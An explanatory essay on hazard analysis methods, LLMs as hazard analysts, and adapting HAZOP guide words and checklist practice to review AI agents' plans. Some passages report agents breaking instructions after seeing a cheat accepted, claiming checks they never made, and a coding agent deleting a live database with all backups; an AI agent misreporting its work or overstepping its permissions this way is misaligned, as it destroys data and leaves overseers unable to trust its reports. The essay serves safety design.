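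Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, tested STPA and two other methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, which look for risks in the links between tasks and between people. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

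The results look better for STPA in McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Four analysts studied an imaginary workplace, each with a different method. The one using STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false-alarm rate and the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four counts:

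(hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) ÷ √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct rejections + false alarms) × (correct rejections + misses)]

It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance level. Long lists of false predictions lower it more than they lower the sensitivity index. The vending-machine students would score about 0.56 with TAFEI and 0.37 with SHERPA, although their sensitivity indices were nearly equal.

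With one analyst per method, nobody can tell whether STPA or the person using it was better. The study by Hulme and colleagues is more informative, and it gives little support to the STPA handbook's claim that STPA always finds more than older methods at lower cost. Neither study included HAZOP, so neither directly tests whether that claim holds for HAZOP.

### Pooling several analysts

If analysts notice different errors, combining their lists should help. In Dallat, Salmon and Goode's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, individuals using Net-HARMS did poorly against an expert analysis, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's results. Experts also reviewed the false alarms, which were predictions missing from the expert analysis, and concluded that they might be credible risks. This suggests that the expert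 analysis, which two of the researchers had written, was incomplete.

The landing study is less encouraging. Pooling analysts and methods gave an index of 0.69, which was better than three of the methods alone but not significantly better than the Human Error Template's 0.66. Stanton and colleagues still recommend using several methods and several analysts. That may be good advice, but their results don't show that this works better than using the best single method.

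The benefit of pooling depends on how the team combines the lists. Suppose three analysts each have a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, and make their mistakes independently:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Three analysts, keeping every prediction | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Three analysts, keeping predictions that at least two make | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

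The majority vote has the best index but misses 35% of the errors, compared with 6% for the team that keeps every prediction. For a dangerous procedure, keeping every prediction seems clearly better as a starting point. A majority vote would also discard knowledge that only one person has. If one engineer knows that the finance team still uses the old database, that knowledge isn't doubtful just because the other reviewers didn't mention it.

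### Language models as analysts

A language model can write a hazard analysis cheaply, so a company could use one to review every plan. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert's. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid.

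Benchmarks that compare a worksheet with an expert's can be misleading, because a worksheet can presumably mention the same equipment and use the same phrases while describing accidents that make no sense. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, of which at most about 13 would have been valid. If an engineer needed five minutes to reject each of the others, that would take nearly two hours per worksheet. The models also relied too heavily on procedural safeguards.

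Those models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. Every case involved the same fault, a car that accelerates when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. The models had to describe the hazard, then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and how easily people could avoid it. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

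The best model scored only 0.261 out of 1 for the resulting safety level, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A program with a few fixed rules, such as treating any collision with a pedestrian as severe, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers thought people could easily avoid a collision, but the model gave the worst rating for avoidability.

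That error was at least on the cautious side. But when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models dismissed real risks much more often. They wrongly put 41% of cases in the lowest category, which needs no special safety requirements, up from 15%. A longer explanation is therefore not a sign of a more careful review.

Wu and colleagues are only partly right that the models describe hazards better than they rate them. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for matching the engineers' account of how the accident would happen. They often left out details such as a bend or a slippery road. The reference texts may explain some of this mismatch. In one published example, the engineers mention a downhill road, but the accompanying summary of the scenario doesn't.

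Engineers agreed on about 90% of the labels in this dataset before a senior colleague settled the rest. But they were checking analyses that other engineers had already written, so two people starting from scratch would probably agree less often.

Evidence on STPA is thinner. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT 78 questions about water heaters of varying complexity. They found that 64% of the answers contained something useful and 59% contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also found ChatGPT unreliable without human help, but thought that with careful design it might outperform experts. In *Large language models powered system safety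 assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini working alone still did not analyze the system as a whole or follow up on their earlier answers.

Models can also be consistent with themselves without agreeing with each other. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* had five models apply STPA to a car's emergency brakes, a medical pump and a drone's landing system. One model listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and another listed 183. Each model's count usually changed little when the researchers repeated the analysis. They had no human analyses for comparison, so the longer list could contain four times as many real hazards or mostly padding.

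Even measuring agreement between models is difficult. The software first compared labels and reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. It then compared words, which showed 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than a comparison of meanings. Another obstacle, noted in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), is that no structured dataset of STPA results exists.

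Scoring a model against an expert's reference worksheet also has the weakness that Dallat and colleagues found, because the model gets no credit for real hazards the expert missed. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) instead had people who knew a portable water plant judge the model's output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. This method is slower but fairer. None of these studies had a model apply SHERPA or go through a written procedure step by step, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model would review an agent's plan.

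### Do several models make the same mistakes?

A company could ask several models to review a plan and pool their answers. This helps much less if the models make the same mistakes. Statisticians can estimate how many independent reviewers a panel is worth from the number of reviewers, *k*, and the average correlation between their errors, *r*:

effective number = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items. The average correlation among them was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

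Choosing better models or different suppliers may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger correlations among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

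These studies tested how well models judge answers rather than how well they find hazards. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested a task closer to finding hazards. Five older models from different companies almost always noticed when one sensor exceeded its safety limit, but none consistently gave a warning when several sensors were high and each was just below its limit. A panel of all five would have missed most of these multi-sensor cases, and their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

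If two reviewers each miss 40% of the hazards, they will both miss 16% if their misses are independent, but about 25% if their misses have a correlation of 0.39. Human reviewers' errors are presumably correlated too. For example, all three HAZOP teams at Texas City missed the same overfilling hazard. None of the studies above measured this correlation among people, so it is hard to say whether adding a person to a panel of models helps more than adding another model. It probably does when the person has information that the models lack.

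Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that models share, and choosing the voting method before applying it to new cases. For agents, a company could plant known faults in 50 plans and record which ones every model misses. Some of these should be faults like the early deletion in step 8 of the original database plan, where each step looks correct. A set with only skipped steps and wrong arguments would overstate the reviewers' accuracy.

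A company can also check predictions against an agent's actual behavior more easily than researchers could with pilots. It could run the agent 1,000 times on copies of its databases and count the errors in the logs. This is a much larger sample than 75 purchases, but an error that never appears in it could still occur in as many as three runs out of 1,000. The reviewer should therefore keep such an error on the list if it would destroy the only backup.

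## Writing procedures and plans that can be reviewed

Two reviewers may predict different errors because they have read the same step differently. Suppose a plan tells an agent to "secure the database before the move". One reviewer takes this to mean making a backup, and another restricting who can log in. When they apply the guide word "skip", the first considers a missing backup and the second considers unrestricted logins. Vague wording limits what a review can find, because reviewers need a single, clear intention to apply a guide word to.

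### Reading a checklist on the flight deck

In the late 1980s, US airlines had three accidents in 15 months in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause. Northwest Airlines Flight 255 and Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 both crashed just after takeoff because their crews had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of a wing that give extra lift at low speed. In the third accident, the crew of a commuter plane did not set full takeoff power. Earl Wiener, who studied human factors in aviation, told the Northwest investigation that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist.

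Degani and Wiener (1990) watched 42 crews on 72 flights and interviewed 15 pilots for a NASA study, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*. They describe two main ways to use a checklist. With a "do-list", one pilot reads out an item, and the other carries it out and announces the result. With "challenge-response", the pilots first set up the plane from memory, then use the list to verify the most important items together.

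A crew using a do-list can easily miss an item after an interruption, because nobody goes back over the work. With challenge-response, the list backs up the pilots' memory and the pilots check each other. Most airlines preferred challenge-response or combined the two methods, using do-lists for jobs such as starting the engines.

In practice, crews often lost both safeguards. Some pilots recited the list from memory or replied before looking at the control. On the Delta flight, a crew member gave the required reply to "flaps" less than a second after the challenge, although the flaps were not extended. Nearly all the pilots interviewed said checklists often became an automatic routine, which some called a "sing-song".

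Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots reply to a checklist item with the value they see, such as "altimeters 30.10", instead of "checked". The same rule would help with agents. An agent should report "0 connections" instead of "verified", and software can reject the report if the log contains no tool call that could have produced the number. Agents usually treat a plan as a do-list, carrying out each step as they read it. A separate program could then check the finished work, as in the challenge-response method, where pilots configure the aircraft first and then use the checklist to verify it.

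### Length, order and interruptions

Airlines disagreed about how long a checklist should be. For the Boeing 757, one airline listed 50 items between engine start and takeoff, and another listed 13. Long lists cover more, but pilots who fly several short trips a day may rush them or skip parts. Managers also tended to add an item after every incident, using the checklist as what Degani and Wiener call a "dumping site".

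Some rough arithmetic shows how much length matters. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear plants that people miss 1 item in 100 on a list with nowhere to mark progress, and 3 in 1,000 if they can tick items off. If each omission is independent, the chance of missing at least one item is:

| Items | Without ticking off | With ticking off |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12% | 4% |
| 50 | 39% | 14% |

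By this measure, ticking items off makes the long list about as reliable as the short one. The software that runs an agent can tick items off automatically, so a longer list may be less of a burden for an agent than for a pilot, but the human reviewer still has to read it.

Interruptions are a common cause of omissions. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet, although there was plenty of fuel in the centre tank. The first officer thought he might have left that tank's pumps off when flap changes and a radio call interrupted the climb checklist. The engines restarted at 12,200 feet.

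Some airlines told pilots to call out "hold" and the name of the item when they had to stop partway through a checklist, but pilots rarely did so. One airline made crews start the list again, which is reasonable only for short lists. Restarting is also riskier for an agent working from a do-list, because it may send a payment twice. A list that only checks the work is much safer to repeat.

Degani and Wiener want the most critical items near the beginning of a checklist, before interruptions become likely. On the Delta flight, the flap check came late in the taxi checklist. The crew thought they were fourth in line for takeoff, but they were cleared to enter the runway within 15 seconds of starting an engine and hurried through the remaining items. Conditions may change after an early check, so Degani and Wiener suggest repeating one or two critical checks just before takeoff.

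They also want "checklist complete" written as the last item on the checklist. Where it was not on the list, some pilots mumbled the call or put the card away without making it, and the other pilot might not notice. An agent can easily write "complete" without having finished every step, so its final report should list each step with its observed result.

### Emergency procedures in nuclear plants

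An event-based emergency procedure covers one kind of accident, such as a broken steam pipe. Operators have to diagnose the accident before they can choose the procedure, and if they misdiagnose it, they may follow the wrong procedure without making any mistakes in the steps. A symptom-based procedure starts from instrument readings, such as a low water level. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the generic procedures for boiling-water reactors work this way and allow operators to respond even to sequences of events that analysts consider very unlikely.

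An agent's plan can likewise base its steps on what the agent observes. "If the network fails, try again" requires the agent to guess the cause of a problem, whereas it can follow "If the copying tool reports no progress for ten minutes, resume writes on the old database and report" without knowing the cause. This approach depends on reliable instruments, though, and a misleading valve indicator contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

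Many plants with Westinghouse reactors also print their emergency procedures in two columns. The left column lists each action and its expected response, and the right column lists what to do if that response does not occur. A reviewer can see at once if the author has not considered failure.

The NRC published guidelines for writing emergency procedures in 1982 (NUREG-0899), after the Three Mile Island accident. NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-64, Supplement 1* (1987) warned that many utilities were still developing their procedures inadequately. In early 1988, the NRC stopped checking whether plants had met their programme commitments and concentrated on whether the procedures were technically sound and usable. At Crystal River 3 in Florida that spring, NRC inspectors found many deficiencies but still judged the procedures adequate for continued operation.

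The NRC (1992) told plant owners that most of the inspections between October 1988 and September 1991 found further problems. The table pairs the eight kinds of error the NRC lists with illustrative equivalents in an agent's plan.

| Error in plant procedures | Equivalent in an agent's plan |
|---|---|
| No suitable instrument for the action | Agent must wait until copying finishes, but no tool reports progress |
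| Incorrect, unnecessary or incomplete steps | No step copies most of the data |
| Actions that accident conditions make impossible | Agent must restore a backup from the server that has failed |
| Equipment out of reach or not in place | Agent lacks permission to use the tool |
| Complex steps or misleading logic | "Do not continue unless writes are not on" |
| Too many or incorrect jumps between procedures | "Follow the backup guide", which refers back to this plan |
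| Inconsistent format or terms | One database is "old", "primary" and "source" in different steps |
| No guidance for critical actions, such as bypassing interlocks | Plan doesn't say whether the agent may override a refused deletion |

A team could apply "skip" or "late" to many of these steps without noticing that nobody could perform them. Running the procedure on a control-room simulator with some instruments switched off would reveal several of the errors. It would not reveal that steam or radiation blocks the way to a valve unless the simulator's designers had included this. The NRC also listed inadequate validation among the weaknesses in the plants' programmes.

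### Rules for an agent's plan

Britain's HSE gives similar advice on wording. Writers should put one action in each step, specify who does it and when, and give limits as numbers. They should place each warning before the step it concerns and explain what could happen. Warnings should not contain actions, presumably because readers may overlook an instruction that has no step number. HSE also prefers that writers include steps in full instead of referring readers to other procedures. After one major incident, investigators found critical information spread across several documents with incorrect cross-references.

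For agents, this advice and the lessons from aviation and nuclear power suggest six rules:

1. Put one action in each step. A reviewer who applies "skip" to "copy and check the records" has to guess which half the agent skips.
2. Name the exact object, such as the server's identifier, so that "other than" has a clear meaning.
3. State the expected result as something the agent can observe.
4. Say when the agent must stop, and what condition it should leave the system in.
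5. Put a hold point before any step that nobody can undo. At a hold point, the agent must wait until a named person releases the next step.
6. Say who may change the plan, and which parts.

A hold point is weak if it exists only in the text, because the agent may ignore it. The company should withhold permission for the next step until the named person has looked at the evidence and released the hold. Someone who approves 50 requests a day may start answering automatically, like the pilots with their checklists. It would help to reserve hold points for irreversible steps and have the approver enter a value instead of clicking "approve".

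The sixth rule matters because frequent changes can confuse people. The checklist for the commuter plane that took off without full power had changed seven times between January and May 1987, and the NTSB suggested that this may have confused crews. The NRC found that some plants did not control revisions properly. In separate guidance on operating procedures, the HSE recommends dating each version and, where appropriate, stating how long it is valid, such as six months.

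An agent can revise its plan many times in an hour, so approval should apply to one exact version. The agent might be free to retry a search or read files in a different order, but it should send the plan back to the reviewer before changing an object, a limit, a stop condition or a hold point.

### One step rewritten

Suppose a plan for tidying a company's staff directory contains this step:

> 4. Clean up inactive accounts, making sure that nobody needs them.

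"Clean up" could mean disabling accounts or deleting them, "inactive" isn't tied to a date, and the agent can't tell who needs what. A reviewer could apply every guide word to this step and learn very little. The rewritten version uses the nuclear plants' layout but puts the expected result in its own column.

| Step | Action | Expected result | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | List accounts in the directory "staff-live" with no sign-in since 1 June | 30 to 60 accounts, and the tool reports that the list is complete | Stop and report |
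| 4.2 | Send the list to the personnel manager | Manager returns a list of accounts to close | After five working days, stop and report |
| 4.3 | Disable the accounts on the manager's list | All of them show "disabled", and no other account has changed | Undo this step and report |
| **Hold** | Wait 14 days, until the IT manager enters the number of accounts to delete and releases 4.4 | Agent receives the number | Leave the accounts disabled |
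| 4.4 | Count the accounts on the manager's list that are still disabled | Same number as the IT manager entered | Stop and report |
| **Warning** | Deleting an account permanently erases its files | | |
| 4.5 | Delete the accounts counted in 4.4 | Directory no longer contains them | Stop at the first failure and list the accounts already deleted |

The guide words now produce specific deviations. Applying "other than" to step 4.5 suggests that the agent might delete the accounts on its original list, including some the manager wanted to keep. Applying "as well as" to step 4.1 might lead someone to mention the payroll program, which has its own account but never signs in through the usual page. If the agent disabled that account, the company would find out on the next payday. The original step had no waiting period to question, but here the reviewer would see that 14 days could be too short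 for a monthly payroll and extend the wait.

The rewriting also made the author decide details such as the cut-off date and who has to agree. But it turned one line into five steps and a hold point, which would be excessive for most of a plan. HSE recommends step-by-step procedures for tasks that are safety-critical, highly complex or rarely performed, or when the user is inexperienced. For other tasks, it suggests a checklist or a diagram.

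### Do detailed procedures invite blind compliance?

One objection to detailed procedures is that people stop thinking and follow them even when the procedures are wrong. Degani and Wiener mention the New Zealand airliner that hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing 257 people. Someone had entered incorrect data into the ground computer that supplied the flight plan, and according to Degani and Wiener, nobody could intervene once the crew had received the plan.

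Evidence suggests that detailed procedures lead people to comply less. At one airline where crews had to check 81 items before takeoff, pilots worried about poor checklist discipline on short flights. Other crews only appeared to comply, giving all the right answers without looking. HSE lists having an easier way to do the task as a common reason people depart from procedures. In its guidance on operating procedures, it warns against making them "needlessly prescriptive" and says the best way to avoid this is to involve operators in the design.

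The objection is therefore a good reason to keep lists short, but a weaker reason to leave dangerous steps vague. When a step states its expected result, a different result gives the reader a reason to stop, even if they don't suspect the procedure is wrong. In the example, an agent that finds 400 inactive accounts has to stop at step 4.1, even if it sees nothing odd about the number. This protection fails if the author chose the wrong range. Neither the NASA study nor the NRC's notices compared how often people question a bad step in detailed and loose procedures, so it is hard to say how large the risk of blind compliance is.

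HSE also says that companies should rely on a procedure to control a risk only after they have made all reasonable attempts to remove or reduce the hazard. If the directory could keep deleted files for a year, a mistake in step 4.5 would matter much less, however well the step was written.

### Do agents follow written procedures?

The 2026 experiments described earlier give some reason for doubt. Oota and colleagues' agents often departed from their declared plans, and most of Vaid's agents broke an explicit instruction after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Precise wording may help, since Muku's agents did much better with an exact schedule than with a vague warning, but the schedule also controlled the order of work.

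These experiments did not test whether an agent follows a procedure written by a person and approved by a reviewer. A company could test this by giving an agent the vague and rewritten versions of a procedure to carry out on copies of its systems. Some copies should contain a planted fault, such as a directory with 400 inactive accounts. The company would count how often the agent departed from a sound step, continued past the fault, or reported a check it had not made. With 100 runs of each version, it would usually detect a fall in errors from 25% to 10%, but not from 2% to 1%. Even a 1% error rate may be too high for an irreversible step, so the company would still need to withhold permission for that step until somebody grants it.

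## Applying adapted guide words to an AI agent's plan

A clearly worded plan gives a reviewer definite steps to question. However, chemical engineers chose the usual guide words for operators and valves, and a step in an agent's plan is a tool call. Some of the words therefore need new meanings, and some agent failures have no guide word. Researchers met a similar problem when they applied HAZOP to robots and machine-learning systems.

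### Earlier adaptations

Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, combined HAZOP with UML, a standard set of diagrams that software engineers use to describe systems. The diagrams show the conditions for each task and the messages that people and robots exchange, including physical ones such as a patient pushing on a handle. Guiochet applied the standard guide words to each property of a condition or message, dropped most of the redundant combinations, and gave the rest fixed meanings.

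One of the robots helped elderly patients stand up and walk. The robot must be in front of the patient when the patient stands up. When the guide word "no" is applied to this condition, the robot is somewhere else as the patient tries to stand, and the patient may fall.

Like a tool call, a message has a receiver, a time, a place in the sequence and parameters. Several of Guiochet's guide-word meanings therefore suit agents with little change. "Other than" can mean that a message goes to the wrong object, and "more" that it goes to more objects than intended.

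Guiochet's group tried the method on the walking robot and two factory robots. For each robot, one analyst did most of the work in less than half a month, and other experts checked it. Recommendations came from 23% of the deviations for one factory robot, 16% for the walking robot and 3% for the other factory robot. Each robot had a different analyst, so the spread may reflect differences between the analysts as much as between the robots. For the walking robot, the method found every hazard from an earlier workshop and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This result is encouraging, but the earlier workshop was only a preliminary analysis, and the method's developers made the comparison.

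The guide words also differed greatly in how often they produced a meaningful deviation. On the first factory robot, the analyst could make sense of 98 of the 112 deviations from applying "other than" to a message's parameters, but only 2 of the 71 from "as well as". If agents are similar, wrong arguments deserve much more of a reviewer's time than extra ones.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* presents HILLS, a method for machines that contain a trained model, and tests it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. The study applied guide words to the vehicle, the way its model was built, and the model's internal layers. "More" and "less" referred to the amount of data. The study added five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data).

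"Wrong" and "incomplete" seem to repeat "other than" and "part of". HILLS's developers acknowledge that choosing guide words is quite subjective, and it is hard to tell from a single vehicle whether the new words found anything the old ones would have missed. HILLS is mainly about how people build a model, whereas a reviewer of a plan needs to know what the agent might do with its tools.

Very little work seems to apply HAZOP directly to agents' plans. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) include it in a catalogue of more than 100 strategies for systems built on language models, but they don't work through a plan. Doshi and colleagues come closest with their calendar assistant, but they used STPA.

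### Ten guide words for tool calls

The table lists guide words for agents. "Proposal" marks a word or meaning that doesn't come from an earlier version of HAZOP and that nobody appears to have tested on agents' plans.

| Guide word | Meaning for a step in a plan | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Agent doesn't take the step | Bridges and Clark, unchanged |
| Part of | Agent takes only some of the step | Bridges and Clark, unchanged |
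| Out of sequence | Agent takes the step too early | Bridges and Clark, unchanged |
| More | Call affects too many records, or agent has wider access than the step needs | Number of objects: Guiochet; access: proposal |
| Less | Call affects too few records, or agent grants or has too little access | Number of objects: Guiochet; access: proposal |
| Other than | Agent acts on the wrong object, or in the wrong environment, such as the live system instead of a test copy | Object: Guiochet; environment: proposal |
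| Repeated | Agent takes a step again after it has already worked | Human Error HAZOP and batch studies |
| Stale information | Agent acts on something that used to be true | Proposal |
| Reported but not done | Agent reports a step it didn't take or a result it didn't get | Proposal |
| Cannot be undone | Agent takes the step correctly, and somebody later needs to reverse it | Proposal |

The guide word "more" has to be redefined for agents because one tool call can change a single record or ten million, whereas a valve can open only so far. "More" should also cover access, because an agent's access limits how much damage it can do.

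Deviations under the guide word "repeated" can be expensive even when no single step does any harm. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that kept passing the same work back and forth until the bill reached $47,000. A run that stopped properly should have cost less than $50.

The evidence for "reported but not done" is more direct. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a pattern in which an agent plans to verify its data, goes straight to a final answer and then claims to have done the verification.

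"Cannot be undone" is the only one of the ten guide words that doesn't describe a deviation from the plan. It makes the reviewer consider what happens after the agent has done exactly what the plan says. This partly answers Leveson (2026), who argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that HAZOP and other old tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. The answer is only partial because a correct step can do harm unrelated to whether it can be reversed.

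The set leaves out "as well as" and "missing". An agent could take a huge number of extra actions, so it makes more sense to check for them once for the whole plan, through permissions and a search backwards from harmful outcomes, than at every step. A reviewer can also find missing steps by comparing each precondition with what earlier steps achieve. The case for leaving out "early" and "late" is weaker. Most steps have no deadline, but a reviewer should add both words for those that do, such as stopping writes at 3 a.m.

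### A worksheet for three steps

The illustrative worksheet below uses the version of the database plan with preconditions and a week's wait before the deletion. It starts with step 3, where the agent stops writes to the old database.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of:** agent stops the website's writes but not the billing program's | Agent's list of programs is incomplete | Invoices reach the old database after the last copy, and the new one never gets them | Row counts in step 5, but only for invoices that arrive before the comparison | Block writes at the database instead of program by program |
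| **More:** agent blocks writes to every database on the server | Command covers the whole server unless the agent names a database | Other departments' programs fail | None in the plan | Give the agent authority over one database |
| **Other than:** agent blocks writes to the spare database from step 2 | Agent is still connected to it after testing the backup | Customers keep ordering during the last copy, and some orders get lost | Row counts in step 5, unless only the contents of records have changed | Try to save a test record through the live application, and continue only if the database rejects it |
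| **Reported but not done:** agent reports that writes are off, although its command timed out | Agent takes the lack of an error message as success | Same as above | Same as above | Have separate software try the test record and release step 4 |

Step 6 points the application at the new database.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of:** agent switches nine of the application's ten running copies | Tenth copy was restarting | Some customers can't order, or their orders go into the old database if it accepts writes again | Precondition of step 7 that every copy uses the same database | Have each copy report its database, and keep the old one closed to writes |
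| **Less:** agent lets the application read the new database but not write to it | Agent copied the permissions of a reporting program | Customers can see old orders but can't place new ones | Test record in step 7, unless the agent saves it with its own login | Save the test record through the application |
| **Stale information:** agent relies on row counts from before an engineer briefly reopened writes | Nobody told the agent | Orders from those few minutes are missing from the new database | Precondition that writes are stopped, which is true again by then | Just before the switch, confirm that the old database hasn't changed since step 5 |

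The last row shows why "stale information" needs its own prompt. Writes had stopped when the agent compared the counts and had stopped again when it made the switch, so both preconditions appear to hold. A reviewer would find the problem only by comparing the database's state at the two moments.

The most dangerous deviation in the plan is in step 8, where the agent could delete the wrong database.

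| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other than:** agent deletes the new database | Both databases have the same name, and the agent reconnected to the new server after check 8.1 | Application stops, and the company loses every order since the move | Backup from step 1, now more than a week old | Give the agent a login that works only on the old server, and back up the new database daily |
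| **More:** agent deletes the backups as well as the old database | Agent's login covers both | New database is the only copy | None in the plan | Keep backups under a login that the agent doesn't have |
| **Reported but not done:** agent reports that the backup is readable without opening it | Agent saw the file in a list and assumed it was sound | Company may have no usable backup | None in the plan | Have separate software restore the backup before it allows the deletion |
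| **Cannot be undone:** agent deletes the right database, and the new one fails the next day | Plan keeps no up-to-date second copy | Company loses recent orders | Backup from step 1, now more than a week old | Back up the new database daily, and delay the deletion |

In the first row, check 8.1 gives no protection. The agent correctly found that nothing was connected to the old database, then deleted a different one. A person reading the log could easily miss this, because both commands use the same name.

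The second row resembles an incident reported by Chen and colleagues, in which a coding agent trying to fix a configuration error deleted a company's live database and all its backups within seconds. The agent's login had too many permissions, and nobody had to confirm the deletion. The company recovered its data only from an internal snapshot that the agent had no information about.

A company can prevent both deviations more reliably with permissions than with instructions. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a data-analysis system with 60 tools and five specialised agents, each with only the tools relevant to its job. The agent that controls motors can't call the tools that overwrite files. For the database plan, the company could give the agent that copies the data no deletion tool and leave step 8 to a second agent.

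Applying ten guide words to three steps would give 30 rows, but the worksheet has only 11. Most of the omitted combinations are harmless or lead to a consequence already listed. For example, stopping writes twice has the same effect as stopping them once. A real worksheet should still record that the reviewer considered these combinations, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a missing one was judged harmless or overlooked.

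### Checks that an agent can report without making

Bridges and Clark's rule against analysing checks would remove check 8.2 from the review. The rule works best for safeguards that act regardless of what anyone reports, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure. But an agent's check protects the company only if the agent makes it, and the next step usually depends on the agent's report.

The rule was never entirely safe for people either. At Texas City, for example, the supervisor initialed unfinished alarm checks. But a procedure can assign a check to a second person, while an agent often checks its own work, so one misunderstanding can make both the action and the check wrong.

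Suppose the agent selects the wrong database once in 1,000 runs, and its check misses this once in 100. If the two errors are independent, a wrong deletion gets through once in 100,000 runs. Now suppose that in half of the cases the agent's confusion carries over to the check, which then always fails:

0.001 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005

A wrong deletion now gets through about once in 2,000 runs, 50 times as often as before. The inputs are invented, but any substantial overlap between the errors has a similar effect.

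A better rule for plans is to leave a check out of the review only if separate software makes it and blocks the next step until it passes. Doshi and colleagues similarly want software outside the agent to enforce its rules. If the agent makes the check itself, the reviewer should apply at least "other than", "stale information" and "reported but not done" to it.

### What a full review would cost

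Ten guide words on a plan with 200 steps make 2,000 questions. At 8.6 minutes a step, the average at Phillips, the review would take:

200 × 8.6 = 1,720 minutes ≈ 29 hours

That leaves 52 seconds for each question. The estimate is probably low, because the Phillips team used only seven guide words. At the same pace per word, ten guide words would take about 41 hours. Even at the lower estimate, a team of five to eight people would spend 143 to 229 staff hours.

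Guiochet's results suggest that one trained analyst could do the review in fewer person-hours. The analyst of the second factory robot considered 2,520 deviations in less than half a month. If that means 80 hours at most, each deviation took under two minutes on average, and 2,000 would take about 63 hours. However, the analyst worked from diagrams that robotics experts had helped to check, and a company may have nothing comparable for an agent's plan.

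Twenty-nine hours of meetings come to only about three and a half minutes per move when spread over 500 database moves. But for a plan the agent will use once, a review this long makes sense only if a mistake could be disastrous.

### Three ways to reduce the work

The simplest way to shorten the review is to screen the steps by consequence. A reviewer spends perhaps a minute on each step considering the worst result its tool call could have, and applies all ten guide words only if that result is serious. If 30 of the 200 steps qualify, the review takes about 7.6 hours instead of 29.

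The weakness is that a step that looks harmless can cause a later step to do harm. In the worksheet, for example, the incomplete list of programs leads to the lost invoices. The reviewer can reduce this problem by also including every step whose result a dangerous step relies on, though this will make the review longer.

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to assess each command before a robot acts on it. The model looks for four kinds of harm in the command itself, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, which makes 12 combinations. One kind covers actions that seem safe but leave a danger behind, such as putting an object where somebody could trip over it. Fixed rules then authorise the command, reject it or refer it to a person. Commands missing critical information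 go to a person, which is a sensible default for agents too. But the rules act only on what the model reports, so they may still authorise a dangerous command if the model overlooks the hazard.

A company could instead **have a model do the whole review**. The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates an empty entry for each type of unsafe control action, so a model can't leave one out unnoticed. The same approach would work for guide words, but it wouldn't ensure that the 2,000 entries were sensible. Most of the scenarios that models produced in the HAZOP test by Lee and colleagues were invalid. If a third of the 2,000 entries were valid and a person needed one minute to reject each of the rest, the rejections alone would take 22 hours. Newer models may do much better.

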